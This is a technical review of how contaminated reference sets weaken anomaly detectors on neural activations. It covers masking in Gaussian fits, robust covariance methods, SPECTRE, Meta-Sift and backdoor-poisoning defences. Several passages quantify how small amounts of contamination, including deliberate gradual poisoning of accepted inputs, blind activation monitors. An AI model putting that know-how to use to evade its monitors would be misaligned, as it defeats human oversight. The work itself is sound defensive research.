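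Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, illustrate masking with two chemical measurements on 59 Italian wines. The ordinary mean and covariance suggest only three mild outliers, while a fit that resists outliers reveals eight. A limit on distances under the ordinary fit helps explain the difference. If the eight wines had identical measurements, their squared distance could not exceed 6.3, which is below the paper's cut-off of 7.4 for two dimensions. The eight wines also shift the correlation between the measurements from 0.10 in the resistant fit to −0.37 in the ordinary fit.

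### Why masking is worse in many dimensions

In one dimension, a squared distance of 99 is still far above 6.6, the textbook threshold for a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Contamination does even less harm if the builder sets the threshold on clean held-out examples, because the larger variance divides every score by the same number and doesn't change their order.

In many dimensions, contamination reduces the weight of one direction but leaves the random variation in the others unchanged. With 4,096 dimensions, the squared distances of normal inputs have a standard deviation of about 90, and the 99 per cent threshold lies about 213 above their mean. An anomaly that adds at most 99 to the squared distance will usually fall below the threshold.

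The table gives detection rates for anomalies far enough out to reach the limit. It assumes a very large fit set, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of clean examples, and contaminants displaced in the same direction as the later anomalies.

| Contaminated share of the fit set | Most the displacement can add | Detection rate, 100 dimensions | Detection rate, 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 100% | 100% |
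| 0.5% | 199 | 100% | 43% |
| 1% | 99 | 100% | 10% |
| 2% | 49 | 83% | 4% |
| 5% | 19 | 12% | 2% |

The detection rate falls to one half when about 2.7 per cent of the fit set is contaminated in 100 dimensions, or about 0.47 per cent in 4,096 dimensions, which is about 23 examples in a fit set of 5,000. For large $d$, this contamination rate is roughly $1/(3.3\sqrt d)$.

Contamination also makes less extreme anomalies harder to detect. In 4,096 dimensions, a detector fitted to clean data would catch about 97 per cent of anomalies with a true squared distance of 400, but with 1 per cent contamination it would catch about 7 per cent.

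These figures leave out the further losses from a small fit set and from anomalies in the threshold set. On the other hand, real contaminants may not all lie in the same direction.

### Contaminants that differ from one another

Suppose each contaminant has a true squared distance of 400 but lies in its own random direction. At a contamination rate of 1 per cent, the contaminants add a total variance of about 4, spread over 4,096 directions. The variance in each direction rises by about 0.1 per cent, so masking is negligible. Much larger scattered displacements would widen the Gaussian more, but they would lower the scores of normal and anomalous inputs, and a threshold set on clean examples, by about the same factor.

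Contaminants that form several groups lie between these extremes. The limit for each group depends on its own share of the fit set. If contaminants make up 1 per cent of the fit set and split equally into ten groups in unrelated directions, each group has a limit of 999 instead of 99, and a detector in 4,096 dimensions could still catch distant anomalies of all ten kinds.

Masking also weakens when later anomalies only partly resemble the contaminants. Suppose we rescale the activations so that normal variance is 1 in every direction, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the contaminants' displacement from the normal mean and the later anomaly's. If we ignore the small shift in the fitted mean, contamination reduces the later anomaly's squared distance by at most a fraction $\rho^2$. If the cosine is 0.5, the reduction is at most a quarter, however many contaminants there are.

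Contaminants often resemble each other because one cause produced them all. The poisoned training images for a backdoor, for example, resemble each other and usually share a label. A shared label affects the choice between a tied covariance and separate ones. Suppose a fit set of 5,000 examples has ten equal classes, and 50 contaminants all belong to one of them. They make up 1 per cent of the set but 10 per cent of their class. With class means and a tied covariance, the limit is 90. With a separate covariance for each class, the limit is 9 for the affected class, and the other nine classes keep a clean fit.

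### The effect on normal inputs

Along the contaminated direction, the average squared distance of a normal input is

$$\frac{\lambda+\varepsilon^2\delta^2}{\lambda+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2}$$

The shift in the estimated mean produces the term $\varepsilon^2\delta^2$, which adds at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ to the average, or about 0.01 at a contamination rate of 1 per cent. The larger variance in the denominator lowers the average by more than this whenever fewer than half the examples are contaminated. Contamination of a Gaussian fit therefore mainly causes missed anomalies rather than false alarms.

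If a builder sets the threshold on clean examples, contamination in the data used to fit the Gaussian lowers detection but leaves the false-positive rate at its target, so the builder can't detect the problem from that rate. Contamination in the threshold set, by contrast, can make the alarm rate suspiciously low.

To recover the lost detections, the builder needs a better covariance estimate, because correcting the mean alone would hardly help. In the example with a true squared distance of 400 and 1 per cent contamination, the masked score is 79.0. Using the true mean with the contaminated covariance raises it only to 80.6.

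### Breakdown point and the minimum covariance determinant

Robust estimators follow the majority of the data. A common measure of their resistance to contamination is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of examples that must be replaced with arbitrary values to make the estimate useless. A mean becomes useless when it can be moved arbitrarily far from its original value. A covariance becomes useless when its largest variance can grow without limit or its smallest can shrink to zero.

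The ordinary mean and covariance have a breakdown point of $1/n$, because a single one of the $n$ examples can move them without limit. The median of a list of numbers has a breakdown point of about one half. A high breakdown point means only that the error stays bounded, and a bounded error in the covariance can still hide anomalies.

The best-known robust covariance estimator is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s. The builder chooses a number $h$ between $n/2$ and $n$, then looks for the $h$ examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much volume the examples occupy, so the method finds the most compact group of that size. Checking every group is feasible only for tiny data sets, so the usual algorithm checks only some of them.

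1. Pick $d+1$ examples at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure every example's Mahalanobis distance from that mean, and keep the $h$ closest.
3. Compute a new mean and covariance from those $h$ examples, and repeat step 2 until the group stops changing. The determinant can't increase at any of these repetitions.
4. Do the same from many random starts, and keep the result with the smallest determinant.
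5. Scale up the covariance, because the most central examples vary less than normal examples as a whole. Then readmit every example whose squared distance is below a cut-off, usually the 97.5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution, and compute the final mean and covariance.

Suppose a one-dimensional fit set contains the values −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 10 and 10. The ordinary mean is 2.5 and the variance is 22.9, so a new input at 10 scores only 2.5. With $h = 6$, the method selects the first six values, which have mean 0 and variance 2, so the new input scores 50 before any scaling. With $h = 7$, it must include one of the values at 10, and the score falls to 4.6.

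A smaller $h$ makes the fit resistant to more contaminants but wastes more data when the set is clean. Hubert and colleagues report that in ten dimensions, with $h$ at about half of $n$, the variance estimates have a relative efficiency of 20.5 per cent before the last step, so the builder would need about five times as many examples to match the accuracy of the ordinary covariance. The last step readmits examples and raises the efficiency to 82 per cent.

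Li and Jin propose choosing $h$ from the data. For each $h$, they measure the squared distance from the selected group to the nearest example outside it. This distance tends to rise as the group takes in more normal examples, then falls once the group includes contaminants, because they widen the covariance. The rule picks the $h$ at the first clear peak. In the eight-value example, the distance is 4.4 for $h = 5$, 50 for $h = 6$ and 4.6 for $h = 7$, so the rule would pick 6.

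In their simulations, the error from a fixed $h$ also depended on how the contaminants were arranged. In one test, 30 per cent of 2,000 examples in 200 dimensions were contaminants in a tight cluster. With $h$ fixed at 75 per cent of $n$, the selected group had to include some of them, and the final mean was 112.7 units from the true mean, compared with 0.26 under the adaptive rule. When the contaminants lay in random directions instead, the fixed $h$ remained competitive because the readmission step kept them out.

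### More dimensions than examples

The MCD needs $h$ to exceed the number of dimensions, $d$. Otherwise the covariance matrix of every group of $h$ examples has a determinant of zero, so the determinant can't be used to choose between groups. In practice, the number of trusted examples, $n$, must be more than $2d$, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than $5d$, which is over 20,000 examples for 4,096 dimensions. Resistance to contamination also falls as $d$ increases, because the highest possible breakdown point is about $(n-d+1)/(2n)$. With 10,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, it is just under 30 per cent.

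A builder with fewer examples can project the activations onto a few principal components and compute the MCD there, but, as usual with truncation, this can miss some outliers. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) describes outliers that lie far from the principal subspace but whose projections onto it may look normal.

*The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (2017) offers a way to keep all the dimensions. It replaces the covariance of each candidate group with a weighted average of that covariance and a fixed target matrix $T$, such as the identity:

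$$\rho\,T + (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma_H$$

Here $H$ is the candidate group and $\rho$ is now the weight on the target. The average always has an inverse, so the method works with fewer examples than dimensions and keeps the good breakdown properties of the original. Hubert and colleagues report that the method performs well in simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions. But like ordinary shrinkage, the method makes anomalies in low-variance directions harder to detect.

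More recent work in high dimensions has made more progress on the mean. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) tests methods that look for directions with more variance than clean data should have and remove examples that are extreme along them. The standard versions assume far more examples than dimensions. When the two numbers are equal, sampling error alone produces estimated variances up to about 4 when the true variance is 1, so a filter that treats variances well above 1 as a sign of contamination would keep discarding good examples.

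Anderson and Phillips added a term of $\sqrt{d/n}$ to the cut-off to allow for this. On Gaussian data with known covariance, the corrected methods were usually almost as accurate as averaging only the clean examples. They also improved on the ordinary mean for embeddings from language and image models. However, Anderson and Phillips left a thorough study of unknown covariances to future work, because estimating a covariance requires many more examples. Their results therefore don't solve the masking problem, which comes mostly from the covariance.

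### SPECTRE and directions of excess variance

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) is the most relevant test of robust covariance on neural activations. It aims to find poisoned images among the training images of one class without a trusted set, using activations from a network trained on those same images.

An earlier defence, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), scored each example along the direction in which the class varied most. This works only if the poisoned images create more variance than any normal difference between images, and Hayase and colleagues found that they often don't. Suppose normal variance is 1 in the widest direction and 0.01 in the direction that separates the poisoned images. If 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones lie 1 unit away, they raise the smaller variance to only 0.034. Dividing the variance in each direction by its normal value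 reveals the poisoned images, because the result is 1 in the widest direction and 3.4 in the direction that separates them.

SPECTRE does this in four steps.

1. Project the activations onto $k$ principal components. The class had 5,000 clean images and the activations had 4,096 dimensions, while the robust estimator needs a number of examples proportional to at least $d^2$.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images with a robust method.
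3. Rescale all the activations with that estimate, which statisticians call whitening. Clean images then have variance close to 1 in every direction.
4. Score each image with extra weight on directions where the variance is still well above 1, and remove the images with the highest scores.

Let $\tilde a_i$ be a whitened activation, $\tilde\Sigma$ the covariance of all the whitened activations, and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ its largest variance. The quantum entropy score, named after a quantity in the mathematics behind it, is

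$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde a_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde a_i}{\operatorname{tr}Q}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert-1}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score concentrates on the direction with the most excess variance. Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$. With that value, if three directions have variances of 3, 1 and 1, the first gets about 96 per cent of the weight.

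Using the ordinary covariance in step 3 would make step 4 unreliable. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that whitening with a covariance that includes the poisoned examples gives every direction the same variance, so a search for excess variance finds the right direction only by chance.

Hayase and colleagues compared the versions on several kinds of poisoned images. Each run removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. The table shows how many poisoned images each version found.

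| Kind of poisoning | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One altered pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Perturbed images with correct labels | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

The robust covariance made a large difference in three of the five rows and none in the last. For the single pixel, the ordinary covariance did better with 500 poisoned images than with 125, although the masking formula implies that more contamination should hide anomalies better. The network had also trained on the poisoned images, and training on more of them probably made it represent them more distinctly. So the experiment doesn't measure masking at a fixed displacement, but it does show that the choice of covariance matters for real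 activations.

SPECTRE's results depend on how many components the projection in step 1 keeps. With 20 components, it removed 76.5 per cent of poisoned images on average across the attacks, but none in the worst case. With 100, it removed 86.8 per cent on average and 4 per cent in the worst case. Too few components can omit the direction that separates the poisoned images, while too many include directions in which clean activations have extreme values that mislead the robust estimator. Choosing the number that gave the highest average score after cleaning raised the average removal rate to 98.2 per cent and the worst case to 87.1 per cent.

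Excess variance is also harder to detect when there are more dimensions. Suppose 1 per cent of 5,000 examples are contaminants with a true squared distance of 100. After perfect whitening, the variance along their direction is about 2. In 4,096 dimensions, sampling error alone would produce estimated variances up to about 3.6, so a variance of 2 would not stand out. In 50 dimensions, sampling error would produce estimates only up to about 1.2.

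Johnston and colleagues adapted the score for quirky language models by treating the trusted set as clean, the reverse of the score's main assumption. They used the trusted set's covariance to whiten a batch of test activations, then looked for excess variance in the batch. The AUROC was 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral, 0.05 and 0.12 higher than with Mahalanobis distance. This detector is offline, so it benefits from seeing the anomalies together.

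The masking formula suggests that a batch detector may tolerate some contamination in the trusted set. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the batch is anomalous and that the displacement is very large. After whitening with the contaminated covariance, the batch's variance along the anomalous direction is about

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

If half the batch is anomalous and 1 per cent of the trusted set is contaminated, anomalies add about 25 times as much variance to the batch as to the trusted set, which is easy to detect in principle. If anomalies are equally rare in both, they add the same variance to each, and there is no excess to find. The method would therefore offer little protection against a rare failure that was already in the trusted set at about the same rate as in the batch.

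### Rare normal groups look like contaminants

The main objection to robust fitting is that it can't distinguish a rare normal group from a group of anomalies. Both are small clusters away from the majority, and the methods described above use only the positions of the examples. A robust fit may therefore discard Portuguese examples that the builder deliberately included in the trusted set.

An MCD fit can exclude almost all of a normal group. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, a normal group makes up 5 per cent of traffic and lies at a squared distance of 100 from the rest. If the fit is based on the majority, the group's members have an average robust squared distance of about 200. The cut-off for readmission is about 130, so fewer than 1 per cent of them return to the fit.

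The next table compares three ways of handling this group with a single Gaussian. In each case, the builder aims for a 1 per cent false-positive rate on the threshold set. The anomalies have a squared distance of 60 and lie in a direction perpendicular to the rare group.

| Treatment of the rare group | Overall false-positive rate | Rare group's false-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
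| Kept in both sets | 1% | 7% | 86% |
| Removed from both sets | 5.9% | Over 99% | 88% |
| Removed from the fit set only | 1% | About 20% | Under 1% |

Removing the group from both sets has the same effect as never collecting it. Removing it from only the fit set is worse for detection, because the group's high scores then raise the threshold. If the 5 per cent were in fact anomalies, removing them from both sets would be right.

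More cautious trimming makes the conflict worse. Statisticians often choose a small $h$ to exclude every possible outlier, but this also excludes more unusual normal examples. SPECTRE removes one and a half times the expected number of poisoned examples, so with 250 poisoned images it discards 125 clean ones even if it finds every poison. Those clean images have high scores, so rare normal groups are likely to lose a larger fraction of their examples than common ones.

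Li and Jin's analysis of Swiss banknotes illustrates the problem with real data. Their adaptive rule, applied to six measurements on 100 counterfeit notes, set 15 aside. Since every note was counterfeit, these 15 were not genuine notes mixed in by mistake. They might have come from another printing, for instance, but we can't tell from the measurements alone whether they belong in a reference set of counterfeits. Li and Jin caution that these counts are not classification accuracies.

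Han and colleagues point out that a defence built only on verified clean examples must treat every deviation as suspect, but a few confirmed poisons can narrow suspicion to particular regions. A builder can therefore use a robust fit to find candidate groups, then inspect several members of each before deciding whether to delete it. If a group is harmless, the builder can keep it in the trusted set and give it its own mean, so that it doesn't widen the Gaussian for everything else.

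If inspection gives no clear answer, the builder could keep the uncertain group as a separate class and send new inputs that fall closest to it for review. This avoids accepting the group as normal or letting it raise the threshold for other inputs. Even if the group is harmless, its inputs would still be reviewed, so this is practical only if the group is a small part of traffic.

Leaving a suspicious group in the fit is riskier when the activations have many dimensions, because contaminating a fraction of a per cent of the reference set may then be enough to hide similar anomalies. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *META-SIFT* that several backdoor defences that rely on a clean reference set are also sensitive to small amounts of contamination.

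## Experiments with contaminated reference sets and attempts to clean them

Zeng and colleagues tested five defences against poisoned training data that each rely on a reference set the defender believes to be clean. They ran each defence with a clean reference set, then again with some poisoned or mislabelled examples mixed in.

To detect poisoned images, the frequency-based detector trains a classifier on clean images and altered copies of them, so that it learns to recognise the traces a trigger leaves in an image's frequency content. To detect backdoored networks, MNTD uses the reference set to train 256 clean and 256 backdoored networks, then learns to tell the two groups apart. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU repair a backdoored network by searching for a pattern that acts like the trigger, adding it to some of the reference images, and retraining the network to label those images correctly.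 MW-Net trains a classifier on data with many wrong labels and uses the reference set to decide how much weight to give each training example.

| Defence | Measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean reference set | Bad examples added | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUROC for backdoored networks | 50% | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% |
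| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 97.4% | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 97.4% | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | Test accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a dramatic loss with less than 1 per cent contamination, but only the I-BAU test, at 0.8 per cent, fits that description. MW-Net kept more than half of its benefit when a fifth of its reference set was mislabelled. I-BAU lost more of its benefit than Neural Cleanse did, even with fewer poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to I-BAU adding the pattern to fewer reference images, which lets the poisoned images more easily outweigh the retraining that makes the network forget the backdoor.

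The figure for the frequency detector is the most striking and probably the least stable. In another experiment in the same paper, the reference set was a random sample of data with 5 per cent poison, so it would usually have contained about five poisoned images in 100. The detector still caught 45 per cent of poisoned images from the same kind of attack. Across five attacks, its detection rate ranged from 0.2 to 53 per cent, compared with 89 to 100 per cent with clean sets. Contamination clearly does this detector severe damage, but the extent must depend on more than the number of poisoned images.

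### Why the figures do not carry over to a density

None of the five defences fits a density to activations. The frequency detector is a trained classifier, and a flexible classifier can learn a lot from one wrongly labelled example. Every poisoned image in this attack carries the same small patch, so one poisoned image labelled clean may be enough to make the detector classify others with the patch as clean.

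A Gaussian can't memorise an example in this way. The damage from masking grows smoothly with the number of contaminants, although it can still grow steeply in thousands of dimensions. An SAE novelty score is more like the frequency detector, since one contaminated example in the reference set makes all of that example's features count as familiar.

### Direct tests and near substitutes

No published study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have added a known fraction of real anomalies to the trusted set of a Mahalanobis or flow detector on a language model. It is less clear whether anyone has done so for an SAE detector. The direct tests of density detectors come from factory inspection, where the anomalies are product defects shown in photographs.

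*SoftPatch+* compares three detectors that use a pretrained network's activations for each small patch of an image. PaDiM fits a Gaussian to them, CFLOW fits a flow, and PatchCore stores a sample of them and measures the distance to the nearest one. When the training images included defective products, PaDiM and CFLOW lost much less accuracy than PatchCore. In the earlier version of the paper, PatchCore's AUROC for locating defects fell by up to 3.7 per cent when the test images were all new, and by up to 40 per cent when the test also included the contaminating images. The second test is harsher than normal use because a stored patch is at distance zero from an identical patch in the test.

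The Gaussian's resilience is encouraging, but the setting favoured it. A defect usually covers a tiny part of an image, so even if 10 per cent of images are defective, a much smaller share of the patches is. *SoftPatch+* points out that defects also differ from one another, often by more than they differ from normal patches. They are therefore less likely to inflate the variance along a single direction than the poisoned inputs for one backdoor, which share a trigger.

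Lyons Keenan and colleagues contaminated a trusted set with inputs that did share a trigger, but only in the half that their detector uses as the reference. The detector doesn't fit a density. The network was a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern blended into the image.

| Contamination of the reference half | AUROC, average over all examples | AUROC, highest class average |
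|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| Same trigger, 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Same trigger, 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| Same trigger, 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| Different trigger, 5% | 0.983 | 0.997 |

The class-wise score started higher and fell further. One likely reason is that the network assigns every triggered image to the same class. If the detector groups images by predicted class, contaminants that are 5 per cent of the whole set make up about a third of that class.

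The result for a different trigger agrees with the masking formula, in which contaminants displaced in an unrelated direction do little harm. But this is a weak test, because the second trigger only slightly warps the image and this network had no backdoor that responded to warping. The network may therefore have processed the warped images almost normally.

Two studies of text also report gradual declines. *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024) added anomalous documents to the training data of a detector that learns from an artificial prediction task. Performance fell slowly, and at 10 per cent contamination it was still better than that of an earlier method trained on clean text. *SIM* (2026) is closer to activation monitoring because it detects anomalous tokens using a language model's embeddings. All the models it compared got worse as contamination rose, although SIM still performed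 well. The contaminants were normal embeddings with random noise added, at three times the standard deviation of the data. Random noise has no preferred direction, so the experiment doesn't test whether a group of similar anomalies can make later ones look normal.

### Choosing clean examples automatically or by hand

A builder who suspects contamination could try to select a clean subset. Zeng and colleagues tested five automatic methods on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Each method ranks images by a measure of abnormality, such as distance from the class average, an unusual training loss, or position along the direction in which activations vary most. The researchers kept the 100 images ranked most normal in each class and counted how many of those in the attacked class were clean.

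| Attack | What it changes | Random choice | Best of five methods | Worst of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats labelled as dogs | Label | 83.3% | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Narcissus | Image, faintly | 90% | 94.0% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Image, faintly | 90% | 92.4% | 72.7% |
| BadNets | Image and label | 66.7% | 76.0% | 62.0% |

No method beat random choice against all four attacks. The zero comes from a method that gets a typical image of each class from the trained network, then keeps the images closest to it. The network had been trained on poisoned images, and the Narcissus trigger pushes an image strongly towards the target class, so the typical image for that class probably included the trigger.

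The percentages describe one class out of ten. At 94 per cent precision in that class, contamination is 0.6 per cent of the whole selected set of 1,000 but 6 per cent within the class. The within-class rate matters if each class has its own covariance.

Zeng and colleagues also recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 data sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10 per cent poison from a different attack, and gave each data set to three people. The inspectors saw every image with its label and marked whether it was clean.

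They missed 8 per cent of the poisoned images when the attack changed only labels, 11 per cent when it changed both images and labels, and more than 86 per cent when it changed images but left the labels correct. They also rejected 9 per cent of clean images on average. Rejecting images at random at that rate would have missed 91 per cent of the poisoned ones.

These rates imply that if an inspector keeps everything that looks clean, contamination falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent when only the labels are wrong, but only to about 9.5 per cent when the labels are right. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with larger ones. For a language model, checking answers is like checking labels, so it misses hidden rules that produce right answers.

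Inspecting only the highest-scoring examples worked well for Bashari and colleagues because they were cleaning a threshold set. It's less reliable for cleaning a fit set, because masking lowers the scores of the contaminated examples.

### Sifting by prediction loss

Zeng and colleagues propose an automatic method called Meta-Sift. It relies on the idea that a classifier trained only on clean data will predict poisoned examples badly, since their labels or features don't fit what it has learned. The method looks for the part $B$ of the data for which training on $B$ gives the highest loss on everything else:

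$$\max_B \sum_{i\notin B} L(\theta_B, z_i), \qquad \theta_B = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i\in B} L(\theta, z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is an example with its label, $L$ is the prediction loss, and $\theta_B$ is the classifier trained on $B$. The method assumes that most examples in each class are clean, so $B$ must contain the majority. Trying every split would be impossible, so the method approximates the answer.

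1. Train a classifier on all the data for one pass.
2. Make a second pass in which a small network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on its loss. Training teaches this network to give low weights to examples that the classifier predicts badly when it learns from the weighted data.
3. Repeat this from several random starts. Apply random crops, rotations, flips and blurs to the images, and average the weights that each image receives.
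4. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

On CIFAR-10, the method selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, in all twelve attack settings. It also selected only clean images when the poison rate was 40 per cent, and on traffic signs, faces and parts of ImageNet. At 50 per cent, where the majority assumption fails, its selections contained 24 to 63 per cent as many poisoned images as random selections would. When Zeng and colleagues disguised poisoned images with noise designed to fool the method, it still selected none of them.

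The frequency detector caught 88.5 per cent of poisoned images in the patch attack with the selected images as its reference set, compared with 89.3 per cent with a clean set. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU did slightly better with selected images than with randomly chosen clean ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest the method favours images with more consistent and robust features.

This preference could harm a density detector. The highest weights go to images that are easy to predict even after random alterations, which makes the selected set narrower than normal data. The method could reliably select only about 5 per cent of a data set across the attacks, so it leaves out most normal examples. Suppose the selected examples have a standard deviation 10 per cent too small in each of 100 dimensions. An otherwise perfect detector, with its threshold set on those examples for a 1 per cent false-positive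 rate, would flag about 23 per cent of normal inputs. Nobody appears to have tested the method with an activation-density detector. It also needs labels or some other prediction task, which a collection of trusted prompts may not have.

### Why the same ranking makes a poor filter

Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift as a baseline for SAGE, their method based on a few verified examples, and obtained much weaker results. They discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked of 50,000 images rather than keeping only the 1,000 highest-ranked. Depending on the attack, this removed an average of 24 to 105 of the 500 poisoned images, whereas random deletion would have removed about ten.

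The two results are compatible, because the poisoned images could fall in the middle of the ranking. The top 1,000 would then be clean, and the bottom 1,000 would be mostly normal images that are hard to predict. Both papers tested Poison Frogs, which Han and colleagues call feature collision. Meta-Sift selected no poisoned images in the first paper, and its lowest ranks contained only 30 to 42 of the 500 poisoned images in the second. A builder can use the ranking to find a small clean set, but can't assume that everything above the lowest ranks is clean. When used as a filter, Meta-Sift also discarded about 900 clean images, which were probably among the more unusual ones.

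Han and colleagues also tested SPECTRE, the robust-covariance method, as a filter against four backdoor attacks that leave labels correct. Its effectiveness varied widely between attacks. After they removed the suspected images and retrained the classifier, the success rate of the Narcissus attack fell from 91 to 12 per cent. The other three attacks choose which images to poison by how much each contributes to the attack. The success rate of one stayed at 90 per cent after cleaning, while the other two fell from 94 to 56 per cent and from 94 to 76 per cent.

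*SoftPatch+* removes suspicious patches instead of whole images. It scores each patch against others at the same position and deletes those with the highest scores. When a new patch is matched to a stored one, the method multiplies the distance between them by the stored patch's outlier score, so matching a more suspicious patch gives a higher anomaly score at the same distance. For a language model, the equivalent would be removing a few tokens from a document. This would preserve more of the normal range, but only if the anomaly is confined to those tokens.

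### Adding accepted inputs over time

Because normal traffic changes, a builder may want to update the trusted set with inputs that the detector has accepted. This broadens the set when traffic drifts slowly, because each new kind of input is similar enough to the old ones to be accepted. It adds few inputs from a missing group that the detector flags almost every time. The flagged inputs enter the trusted set only if someone reviews them and finds them harmless.

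Every missed anomaly also enters the trusted set and makes similar anomalies easier to miss. Suppose 1 per cent of traffic is one kind of anomaly, with a true squared distance of 400 in 4,096 dimensions. Each round, the builder refits the Gaussian to a large number of inputs accepted in the previous round. A separate, clean threshold set keeps the false-positive rate at 1 per cent. The last column shows the results when verified clean examples make up half of every fit set.

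| Round | Contaminated share, accepted inputs only | Detection rate, accepted inputs only | Detection rate, half verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 93% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 84% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.17% | 61% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.40% | 26% | 91% |
| 6 | 0.75% | 11% | 90% |

The decline in the detection rate depends on how common the anomalies are. If they made up 0.1 per cent of traffic, the rate would stay close to 97 per cent even without verified examples. An attacker can make anomalies more common by sending many similar inputs, starting with ones that barely differ from normal traffic.

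A fixed core of separately verified examples is the most useful safeguard, but mixing it into the fit set only slows the decline in detection, which in the example continues after the sixth round. The core is more useful for setting the threshold, which should never be set on accepted inputs. Accepted inputs have already scored below the old threshold, so a new threshold that flags the top 1 per cent of them must be lower. Even if the scores didn't change, the false-positive rate would rise to almost 10 per cent by the tenth round.

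The builder can also keep a second detector fitted only to the core and review inputs that it flags but the updated detector accepts. Some of these inputs will reflect harmless changes in traffic, and others may show that the updated detector has learned to accept an anomaly. Rescoring stored known anomalies after each update checks for this more directly, but only for anomalies of those kinds. Limiting how many examples can come from one user or source makes deliberate contamination harder.

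Confirmed anomalies should go into a separate labelled collection. There they can help identify similar examples in the trusted set and improve an offline detector like the one Johnston and colleagues describe.

Random audits can check accepted inputs before they enter the trusted set, but they need to be large. If 0.5 per cent of accepted inputs are anomalous and the inspector recognises every anomaly, about 600 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the inspector misses 86 per cent of them, as people did when images changed but labels did not, the same chance requires about 4,300 checks.
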